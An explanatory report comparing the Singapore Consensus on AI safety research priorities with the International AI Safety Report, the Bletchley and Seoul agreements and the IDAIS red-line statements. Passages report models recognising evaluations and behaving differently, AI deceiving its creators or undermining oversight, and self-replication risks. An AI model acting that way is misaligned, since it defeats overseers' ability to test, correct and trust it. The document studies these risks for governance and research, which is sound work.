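# The Singapore Consensus compared with other international AI safety agreements and reports

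## The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities lists technical research problems that scientists from competing companies and countries agree are worth working on, and briefly explains each one. The problems concern general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide range of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so. The first edition came out in May 2025, after Singapore's government convened the scientists that April, and the second came out in July 2026, after the government convened them again that May.

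The project developed alongside a series of government meetings on AI. The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments signed a declaration on AI risk. Summits followed in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and Delhi (February 2026). Over the same years, several governments set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Within about six weeks in mid-2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the G7 included AI executives in its leaders' meeting at Évian and the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva to discuss AI governance. The Singapore meetings are smaller and mostly for researchers.

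### Making the 2025 edition

Josephine Teo (2025), Singapore's minister for digital development and information, said in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* that the first conference, in December 2023, had settled on twelve questions about the future of AI. She said the second, which she opened in April 2025, was to "co-create a roadmap for global AI safety research".

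A planning committee of eight drafted that roadmap before the participants met: Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of the Mila institute in Montreal, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Max Tegmark of MIT, and Luke Ong of Singapore's Nanyang Technological University. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence survey that Bengio also chairs, and on thirteen other research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British safety institute. The draft went to every participant. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it on 26 April 2025, and it was then revised several times in response to participants' written and in-person comments. Participants could add problems and object to wording, but the committee had already set the structure.

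*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is therefore a consensus only in a modest sense. It synthesises points of broad agreement, and its account of the process mentions no vote or threshold that a proposal had to pass. Contributors spoke in their individual capacities, so the participation of people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta does not commit those companies to anything, and no government signed the document. It excludes AI policy research, but insists that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety. The organisers' web page, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI), calls the result a "living document", open to further views. Policy was to be considered later, and Teo hoped the day would contribute to a roundtable of digital ministers a month afterwards.

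The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus sorts AI safety research into three areas: assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use.

Under risk assessment, one open problem is how to let an outsider test a model when neither side fully trusts the other. The auditor wants deep access, but the developer wants to protect its trade secrets, especially the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer who knew the tests in advance could also tune the model to pass them. Song and colleagues propose "double-blind" infrastructure, in which the auditor cannot directly reach the parameters and the developer cannot learn which tests the auditor ran. They consider this feasible, but researchers still need to work out how much access each kind of test requires and how to engineer the system.

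Development covers the usual stages of safety engineering, which are specifying what the system should do, building it, and verifying that it does so. Open-weight models are a hard case because anyone can download their parameters and retrain them. In 2025, a few dozen steps of fine-tuning (further training) on a small set of harmful examples were often enough to undo the best available protections. The research problem is to build safeguards that survive such tampering.

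In the third area, control, the most ambitious item is scalable oversight, the attempt to have weaker systems supervise stronger ones. A developer might give the weaker overseer more computing time, or have two strong systems debate each other. Song and colleagues concede that these techniques may fail with superhuman systems. They cite work by an MIT group that tries to quantify how reliable a chain of oversight is when each system in it supervises a more capable one.

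The areas aren't sharply separated. For example, a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons could count as part of the system's design or as a control placed on the system, depending on what one considers part of the system.

### Why rivals would share research

A common list of research priorities is of little use if the parties don't share what they find. The Singapore Consensus addresses this with the "area of mutual interest", a concept from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall and colleagues. The term means research that developers would find it in their own interest to share, because it gives competitors little advantage and prevents harm that would fall on everyone. Similarly, Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but collaborate on aviation safety information and standards.

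The first AI example in the 2025 edition is the risk threshold, a measured level of capability or danger beyond which a developer must act. Another is a shared record of serious incidents, which closely follows the aviation model. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds what may be the clearest example, shared filters that remove child sexual abuse material and bioweapon protocols from training data. These filters are easy to pass on, and no developer gains from having such content in its data.

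The analogy weakens as the research gets closer to capability. A good method for eliciting a model's hidden cyberattack skills might well make the model more dangerous in the wrong hands, whereas an accident report does not make a rival's aircraft more dangerous. Song and colleagues write that a company may gain by warning others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Rivals can therefore share some parts of safety testing but not others. The 2026 writers are more cautious still. They exclude areas of sensitive intellectual property, and they warn that scalable oversight could help developers build systems beyond what people can reliably monitor.

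### What the 2026 edition changed

The second meeting, now called the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, according to the report. The event page of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, gives 17 May as the start date. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part. The committee had grown from eight people to fourteen, with new members from the Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI and the industry body Frontier Model Forum.

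The largest structural change is a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing institutions and infrastructure for failures and misuse that prevention does not stop. In 2025 this was one paragraph at the end of the control chapter. It now has its own chapter, which covers how to monitor AI's spread through society, how to respond to incidents, and what infrastructure is needed for AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks over many steps with little human oversight). Bengio and colleagues explain the change by saying that growing numbers of incidents show that efforts to prevent harm are not enough by themselves. The remedies they list include patching software flaws faster and screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA, so that an attacker with a capable chatbot still cannot obtain the materials.

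The document also identifies three groups of problems as critical in light of the past year. The first is misuse, where it reports that new models abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. The second is open-weight models, which it estimates are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The third is AI that undermines oversight. Some models now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The evaluation company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that the results could not provide reliable evidence of how aligned the model was, because it so often remarked that it was being evaluated. Developers also use AI to supervise other AI inside their own laboratories, and may struggle to verify the supervising models.

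Both editions of the International AI Safety Report discuss tamper resistance. The 2025 edition describes resistance to dozens of fine-tuning steps, while the 2026 edition reports that the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstand several hundred. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but a determined attacker could overcome either level of resistance quickly. Filtering the training data looks more promising. Researchers who removed text about biological hazards before training produced a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models given the usual treatments after training.

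The Singapore Consensus also adds a guide for officials, which regroups the research under seven policy areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health, agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. Each entry explains what is at stake and points to the relevant technical sections. The Consensus repeats that it is "not a policy document", though this part is plainly written for policymakers.

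#### The companion report on agents

The 2026 edition comes with a second document, on managing the risks of AI agents. Unlike the main document, it collects what companies and regulators already do and proposes little new research. Its ten principles are grouped by stage of an agent's life cycle. Least privilege, traceable identity and auditability apply to design. Validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability apply to testing and release. Runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight apply to operation.

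Least privilege is the best-established principle. An agent should hold only the permissions its current task requires, and those permissions should change with the task. Singaporean and Chinese guidance both include this requirement, and OpenAI runs its Codex coding agents in isolated environments with network access off by default. Human oversight, which requires a person to approve risky or irreversible steps, works less well in practice. Anthropic and Perplexity have both told the US standards agency NIST that users grow tired of confirmation prompts and begin to approve without looking. The companion suggests graduated autonomy, under which people supervise an agent less closely as it builds a record of reliable performance.

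They call their findings exploratory and state that the controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not an agent that works as built and competently pursues the wrong goal. A company could therefore satisfy all ten principles without addressing this danger, which is similar to one of the three that the main report considers most pressing.

### The International AI Safety Report

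The Consensus relies throughout on the International AI Safety Report, an older and larger document. Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI, and the report is the result. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025. Shorter updates appeared between editions. The second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out in November 2025 and covers technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

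The three chapters of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) tell governments what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and what techniques exist to manage them. The Report "does not make specific policy recommendations", and its foreword presents it as evidence to inform decisions that others will take. The Singapore Consensus describes itself as an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report. Unlike the Report, it calls for more funding for safety research and wider sharing of research results.

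The Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The Consensus credits the Report for this idea and builds on it by considering what research would ease the dilemma. Its 2025 edition proposes methods from nuclear safety and aviation, such as scenario planning, structured pooling of expert judgement, and diagrams that trace how one failure leads to another. Engineers in those fields routinely use these methods to reason about accidents that have not yet happened, but AI developers mostly do not.

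Both editions of the Consensus also credit the Report for their layered structure, and each chapter opens with a pointer to the matching part of the Report. In 2025, risk assessment pointed to chapter 3.3, development to 3.4.1 and control to 3.4.2. The 2026 edition does not update all of these pointers. Its new resilience chapter correctly points to chapter 3.5 of the 2026 Report, but the risk assessment and development chapters still cite the old numbers. In the renumbered Report, 3.3 covers technical safeguards and 3.4 covers open-weight models. The slip is small but inconvenient for anyone tracing a research priority back to its evidence.

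Many of the same people work on both the Consensus and the Report. Bengio chairs the Report and sat on both Singapore committees. Sören Mindermann, scientific adviser to the Report's chair during its planning, coordinated the writing of the 2025 Consensus and was a lead writer of the 2026 one. Stephen Casper, a member of the Report's writing group, was also a lead writer in 2026. Russell, Zhang and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua advise on the Report and sat on the 2026 steering committee. This overlap keeps definitions consistent and lets findings pass quickly between the two, but it also means that their agreement, for example on loss of control, is not independent confirmation.

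The Consensus and the Report differ in government support. The number of countries backing the Report fell from 30 for the first edition to 29 for the second, after the United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition and then declined to back it. The 2025 Consensus describes the Report as "backed by 33 governments", but that figure includes the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Bengio credits the first edition's advisory panel to 30 countries and these three bodies, and Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, wrote of 33 "countries and intergovernmental organizations". The 2026 Consensus gives only the number of national governments, 29. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) counts 29 nations and the same three bodies for the second edition, which matches the panel list in the Report itself.

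The Report states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supports it. Each supporting government nominates someone to the panel, which gives only technical feedback. Still, governments commissioned the Report, and Britain's AI Security Institute supplies part of its secretariat. One government backs the Consensus, as host, and some officials contributed to it.

The two documents also diverged in scope in 2026. The Report narrowed to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability and dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which its first edition had covered. The Consensus broadened its scope and gave child safety, mental health and the economics of agents their own headings.

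### Priorities and their limits

A list of priorities this broad, covering nearly every line of technical safety research, can be criticised for not setting priorities at all. That criticism is largely fair for the 2025 edition. Its three chapters range from the mathematics of formal proof to the adaptation of social institutions. The text often describes a field as immature or important, but it does not rank the fields, estimate their costs or suggest who should go first.

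The 2026 edition sets priorities more clearly, but unevenly. Of its three urgent groups, the one on misuse refers the reader to chapters 2, 3 and 4, which make up most of the report. The other two are more selective. The group on AI that undermines oversight lists a few sections and quite specific work: tests that a model cannot tell from ordinary use, and ways to verify AI supervisors. Omissions and changes in tone also indicate priorities. Corrigibility, the study of how to build agents that accept correction or shutdown, and targeted model editing both had entries in 2025 but have none in the 2026 main report. The 2025 edition said that interpretability, the effort to read a model's internal workings, offered a unique view of its "cognition", while the 2026 edition calls it unclear how much unique practical value the main techniques have. On child safety, the 2026 edition says that the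 science is comparatively mature and that standards and adoption are limiting progress.

A funder can learn from this where the contributors have grown more worried or less enthusiastic, but not whether to put money for a single programme into tamper-resistant models or better tests. The contributors agree that these problems matter, but Bengio and colleagues write in the conclusion to the 2026 Consensus that "not all contributors agree on how to best prioritize" the objectives. They add that they drafted the text in English, with contributors from only some parts of the world.

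The executive summary of the 2026 edition also acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The chapter on development is more cautious, saying that they could likely have prevented some, and neither passage gives a count. The chapter lists ordinary methods: careful instructions to the model, fine-tuning, adversarial testing and monitoring. The conclusion goes further, saying that researchers had predicted some of the year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives were not enough to prevent them.

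If that is right, a better research agenda would not have stopped those incidents, and the writers acknowledge that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck. The one research question they draw from this is why organisations fail to apply safeguards they already have, and they ask governments for transparency and reporting rules that would let outsiders find out. They also call for stronger incentives and accountability for developers. How to design such measures is a question for policy research, which both editions of the Consensus leave out.

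## The Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul commitments and the IDAIS statements

Other documents address what developers and states should do about dangerous AI, a question the Consensus leaves out. Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, and companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and have issued a series of statements there.

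### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Declaration, and New Zealand joined a year later. The list of countries in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) includes the United States, China and Singapore. The British hosts called it "a landmark agreement" in *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023). The range of signatories justifies that description better than the text does.

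The governments were most worried about "frontier" AI, by which they mainly meant general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced then available. People might deliberately misuse these models, or lose control of them because the models do not follow human intent. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation. They accepted that the models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

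The Bletchley Declaration commits governments to little beyond building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing their own risk-based policies, which may differ with national circumstances and law. It gives developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encourages them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. It sets no test that a model must pass and creates no body to check compliance, so it would be hard to accuse a government that did nothing of breaking its commitments.

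The International AI Safety Report grew out of the summit, where the governments also resolved to meet again in 2024 and to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. One could see the Consensus as a late contribution to that network. It specifies which research is needed, which the Declaration does not, but no government signed it.

On the second day, a smaller group went further. In *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), ten countries, the EU and a group of leading AI companies recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on testing. China was not among them. So many countries probably agreed to the Bletchley Declaration because it required little of them.

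The word "safety" then dropped out of the summits' names. France held an AI Action Summit in February 2025. Wilhelm (2025) writes in *AI Policy Corner* that it stressed the benefits of AI over its risks. India held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul Declaration, one of two similarly named agreements from the Seoul summit, is a statement by governments. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU. The same group, which does not include China, had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. The leaders affirmed their dedication to international cooperation, and an annex led to the Network of safety institutes. According to *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK government), governments also aimed to develop proposals on severe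 risks before the Paris summit.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, by contrast, are promises by companies. Sixteen signed at first, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from Abu Dhabi and Zhipu from China. Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

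Each company's central promise is to set risk thresholds, the points at which a severe risk from its models would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The company must also explain how it will keep risks below these thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company was to publish all of this in a safety framework by the Paris summit.

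The Seoul commitments are much more definite than anything in the Bletchley Declaration or the Consensus, but they are voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds, though it should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". It may also change its approach if it publicly explains why.

#### Have the companies kept their promises?

Some signatories have not kept even the easiest Seoul commitment, which is to publish a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) found that twelve companies had done so by December 2025. That leaves eight of the twenty signatories without a published framework, including all three Chinese companies (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

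The most detailed assessment of the twelve frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI. It scores each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The researchers gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will", and two further researchers reviewed all the scores.

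Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low marks.

Two of the criteria directly concern what the companies promised in Seoul. No company scored above 50% on halting development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily" shut a system down. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on setting thresholds that an outsider could measure, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. OpenAI was an exception, as one of its thresholds is a model that makes a generation's worth of AI progress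 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

The criteria behind these scores demand more than the Seoul text does, so a company could honour its commitments and still score badly. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies wrote rather than what they did, and a cautious company may write a vague policy. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Still, the Seoul text requires that outsiders can learn what a company will do, and the evidence on that requirement is fairly damning.

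Since then the promise to stop has weakened. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first framework of this kind in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains the company's argument that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

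Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They point out that a footnote in the old pledge already let the company relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Anthropic kept its existing protections and now publishes regular risk reports, so it has met the Seoul requirement to explain changes publicly. It is less clear how a developer that no longer promises to stop meets the commitment not to deploy a model whose risks it cannot contain.

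Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded the safety frameworks of nine companies and gave none higher than a B-. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that several companies have published fuller frameworks, but concludes that these "have weak teeth".

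The enforcement that exists comes from outside the Seoul commitments. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give their frameworks to the EU AI Office. Both rules build on the kind of document that the Seoul signatories promised to write, so the commitments may matter more as a template for law than as a promise.

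### The IDAIS statements

The IDAIS statements are appeals by individuals, most of them scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first dialogue near Oxford in October 2023. The resulting statement, published the day before the Bletchley summit opened, called for coordinated research and governance to prevent unacceptable risks.

IDAIS's second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced its best-known statement, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which lists red lines that no AI system should cross. Under it, AI must not be able to replicate or upgrade itself without explicit human approval and help. AI also must not unduly increase its own power or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. The other red lines rule out systems that can carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own and systems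 that deceive their creators.

The scientists then presented the list to senior Chinese officials and to executives. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* mentions that Kai-Fu Lee of 01.ai was among the executives. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* (IDAIS). Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement, and his company signed the Seoul commitments two months later. But by December 2025, neither Zhipu nor 01.ai had published a safety framework.

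In Venice in September 2024, the scientists considered how states might enforce such limits. They called AI safety a "global public good" and proposed that states set up agreements and institutions for AI emergencies. They also proposed requiring developers to give assurances of safety. Under *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the text published in Noema, developers would have to show their domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. The third proposal was to fund research into verification, so that countries can check one another's safety claims. The signatories also suggested making market access conditional on meeting global standards.

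The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 was about deception. The scientists argued that some systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. They called on governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring before and after release, on the international community to establish verifiable red lines with a body to coordinate them, and on developers to work on systems that are safe by design.

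The fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (Tsinghua University, 2026) contains the full statement, which is longer and more technical than the term "red lines" suggests. It concentrates on people misusing AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The signatories predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They also called for measures that are in the 2026 Consensus, such as filtering dangerous biology out of training data and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

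None of these statements is binding, and IDAIS cannot make governments respond. Others have taken up the idea of red lines, however. The World Economic Forum (2025) cited the Beijing statement in arguing for limits on AI behaviour, and a separate Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025. Agreeing on the details is harder. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting in Athens, lists proposed red lines on subjects from manipulation to autonomous weapons, but says that they "do not represent full consensus among participants".

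#### The same people in two settings

Six of the eight people who planned the 2025 Consensus had already signed at least one IDAIS statement: Bengio, Russell, Zhang, Xue Lan, Dawn Song and Max Tegmark. Tegmark is also president of the Future of Life Institute, so its index is not fully independent of the Consensus. In 2026 all four founders of IDAIS sat on the Consensus's steering committee. Among Singapore's officials, Lam Kwok-Yan, who heads the country's AI safety institute, signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and Ong Chen Hui of IMDA signed the Venice statement.

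The IDAIS statement signed in Shanghai demands international red lines, while the Singapore Consensus is a long list of research problems. The most likely explanation is who took part. About thirty people signed the Shanghai statement, and they spoke only for themselves. In Singapore, the organisers had to find wording for more than 100 participants at a meeting hosted by a government. Some of those participants worked for companies that a treaty would restrain. Research problems are easier to agree on, because researchers who disagree about banning self-copying AI can still agree that somebody should be able to test for it.

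A reader who knows only the Singapore Consensus could think its organisers are neutral on regulation, but many of them plainly are not.

### One threshold in five documents

The five documents would give very different guidance to a developer that finds its new model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help.

The Bletchley Declaration names cybersecurity as a special concern and encourages developers to be open about their plans for monitoring their models. It does not suggest a level of capability at which they should hold a model back. The International AI Safety Report sets out the evidence on AI and hacking and describes how developers use thresholds, but leaves it to others to decide where a threshold should lie. The Singapore Consensus treats thresholds as a research problem that rivals could usefully work on together. Such research would help engineers test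 a model, but would not help managers decide whether to release it.

Under the Seoul commitments, the developer should have set a threshold in advance and should withhold the model if it cannot reduce the risk. In practice, the outcome depends on what the company wrote in its framework. Meta's framework describes almost exactly this case, the fully automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. Google DeepMind once had two cyber thresholds with quantitative benchmarks, but Stelling and colleagues found that it had merged them into one less precise threshold. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. xAI's Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capability. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer refers to cyber operations.

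The IDAIS statements are the strictest. The Beijing statement draws a red line at AI that can carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, which this model may well be able to do. The London statement is more practical. It calls for governments and developers to jointly set cyber thresholds that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. It also calls for these rules to be set in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", which looks very much like a criticism of the Seoul commitments. But such a compact needs tests that work, and the Singapore Consensus still lists the methods for building them as an open problem.

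| Document | Author | Addressee | Content | Force | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | Scientists convened by Singapore | Researchers and funders; since 2026 also officials | Research priorities | None | Second edition, July 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report | Experts chaired by Bengio, with government backing | Policymakers | Evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards | None | Second edition, February 2026 |
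| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | The signatories themselves; developers | Shared concerns and an agenda for cooperation | Political, without specific duties | Further summits; the Report |
| Seoul commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | The signatories themselves | Risk thresholds and a promise not to deploy above them | Voluntary; some laws now refer to company frameworks | 12 frameworks by December 2025; weaker pause pledges since |
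| IDAIS statements | Chinese and Western scientists | Governments and developers | Red lines, safety assurance and verification | None | Five meetings, the latest in April 2026 |

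## Who has cited the Consensus, and what followed

The Singapore Consensus is not binding, so it has an effect only if people choose to use it. A mention in a speech or document is the weakest evidence of use. Stronger evidence would be a laboratory or institute choosing or changing a project because of the Consensus. The strongest would be funding or policy that followed from it, such as a grant call for the problems it lists. The organisers give a reason to look for funding, since IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange* argues that countries need to cooperate to "optimise limited resources".

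Nearly all the public evidence of the Consensus's influence consists of mentions, mostly from Singapore. No other government, foreign safety institute or funder is known to have clearly credited the Consensus for a decision. Unreported cases may exist, because institutes and funders often don't publish their reasons and the 2026 edition is only about five months old.

### Governments and international bodies

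The Singapore Government's *NAIS update*, a May 2026 revision of the national AI strategy, says that the 2025 edition of the Consensus "has since been cited internationally as a practical contribution" to the safety research agenda. The update does not name any document that cites the Consensus.

The passage is in the chapter on Singapore's international role, which also covers attending summits and working with Southeast Asian neighbours. The chapter on research, which covers more than S$1 billion of public spending, does not mention the Consensus. Singapore's strategists seem to regard it mainly as diplomacy.

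Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, named the Consensus in its factsheet for the February 2026 New Delhi summit, *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), while announcing a second Exchange. The factsheet announced only this meeting for the Consensus, but it reported a firmer result on another subject. Singapore had co-chaired a working group with India and Canada, and the summit endorsed the group's plan for a network of institutions that use AI in science. One aim of the network is to create "funding linkages" between its members.

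Lee Tiedrich, a senior adviser to the 2026 International AI Safety Report and not a Singapore official, brought up the Consensus in New Delhi while moderating a panel with Josephine Teo. According to the transcript, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Tiedrich cited it as an example of Singapore being "at the forefront of AI governance" and asked how to turn such science into usable tools. Teo replied that Singapore owns no aircraft technology but cannot run an air hub without caring how safely others build aircraft. She later said she hoped the second Exchange would update the research priorities, and she expected systems of many interacting agents to feature prominently.

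Tiedrich's remark is still only a mention, and it came from an adviser to a closely related report. A citation by Bengio and colleagues in that report would also be weak evidence, because several of them would partly be citing themselves.

Teo mentioned the Consensus in one sentence at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. According to *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Intervention at the Global Dialogue* (2026), she said Singapore had hosted the experts who developed it because "so much is still unknown about AI risks". She did not ask other states to adopt the priorities or pay for the research. The trade publication GovInsider described the 2026 edition in its report on the meeting, *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*, but quoted no other government on it. The report also quoted the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres,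 urging countries to align on how they test AI systems and measure risk. This is close to the Consensus's aims, but the quoted remarks do not mention it.

The UN Development Programme has a closer connection, as one of its staff, Robert Opp, contributed to the 2026 edition. In May, Teo said that the programme was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a local organisation, to connect the Exchange with the Geneva dialogue. This could become an example of the Consensus being used, but so far it shows only an intention to connect the two.

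*Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI site, calls the Consensus a "globally aligned research roadmap", but it is not an international endorsement. Staff of Singapore's own IMDA wrote it. They also belong to the OECD's network of experts, but the article carries a disclaimer that the opinions are theirs and not necessarily the organisation's. It argues that the Consensus gives practical content to the OECD's AI Principles, and that the OECD's new indicators, which compare AI systems with human abilities, support the Consensus's work on risk assessment. Both links may be sensible, but Singapore's officials drew them. Karine Perset of the OECD contributed to the 2025 edition of the Consensus, which is better evidence of the OECD's interest than the article.

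### Safety institutes

Officials and publicly funded researchers from many countries helped write the Consensus. The table counts contributors from selected public bodies, using the lists published in 2025 (Song et al.) and 2026. It leaves out Singapore, which supplied many more as the host.

| Country or organisation | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI safety institute (3); research funder ARIA (1) | AI safety institute (1) |
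| Japan | AI safety institute (2) | AI safety institute (1) |
| South Korea | AI safety institute (2) | AI safety institute (2) |
| France | AI safety institute INESIA (1); computing institute Inria (1) | Inria (1) |
| European Union | AI Office (1) | AI Office (1) |
| Netherlands | Economics ministry (1) | None |
| Australia | Science agency CSIRO (1) | None |
| India | None | IT ministry (1) |
| China | Chinese Academy of Sciences (2); Beijing Academy of AI (1); Shanghai AI Lab (2) | CAICT (2); Shanghai AI Lab (5) |
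| United States | New York City's technology office (1) | None |
| International organisations | OECD (1) | UN Development Programme (1) |

No US federal body appears in either list. American contributors came mostly from companies, universities and non-profit groups. The federal government contributed indirectly to the first edition, since the planning committee drew on work by the standards agency NIST.

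China's participation was more official. CAICT, which joined in 2026, is a research institute under the Chinese industry ministry, and the Shanghai AI Lab also has state backing. The Consensus brought researchers linked to the Chinese state together with several Western and Asian safety institutes, which is an achievement, but it isn't even an informal agreement between the Chinese and American governments.

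Helping to write the Consensus is also different from citing or using it. An official who comments on a draft does not commit an institute to anything. Officials' involvement also makes later agreement harder to interpret, because if three people from the British institute help to write a list of priorities, the list will probably include much of what that institute already does.

In the British case, the documented influence is that of the institute on the Consensus, which drew on the institute's research agenda. An agenda that credited the Consensus for a new project would be evidence that the Consensus had also influenced the institute.

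Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) appears in the institute's online list of resources. Other entries describe tests of whether AI agents leak private data, which would fit well under the Consensus. But the institute doesn't present those tests there as a response to the Consensus, so its listing of the document counts only as a mention.

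### The offers of funding

The closest thing to evidence that the Consensus has attracted funding is a remark by Teo. Opening the main conference of the second Exchange on 18 May 2026, she said Singapore was "encouraged by offers of funding" for the research projects "prioritised through the Consensus", and hoped the projects would help to "move us from dialogue to action". *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026) names no funder, sum or call for proposals. Two months later, the 2026 edition of the Consensus still expressed only the hope that it could "inform research funding".

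One of these offers may well have come from the Future of Life Institute, which makes grants and supported the 2026 Exchange. Right after the remark about funding, Teo mentioned that she had met the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that morning. This evidence is circumstantial, and she did not say that he had offered anything.

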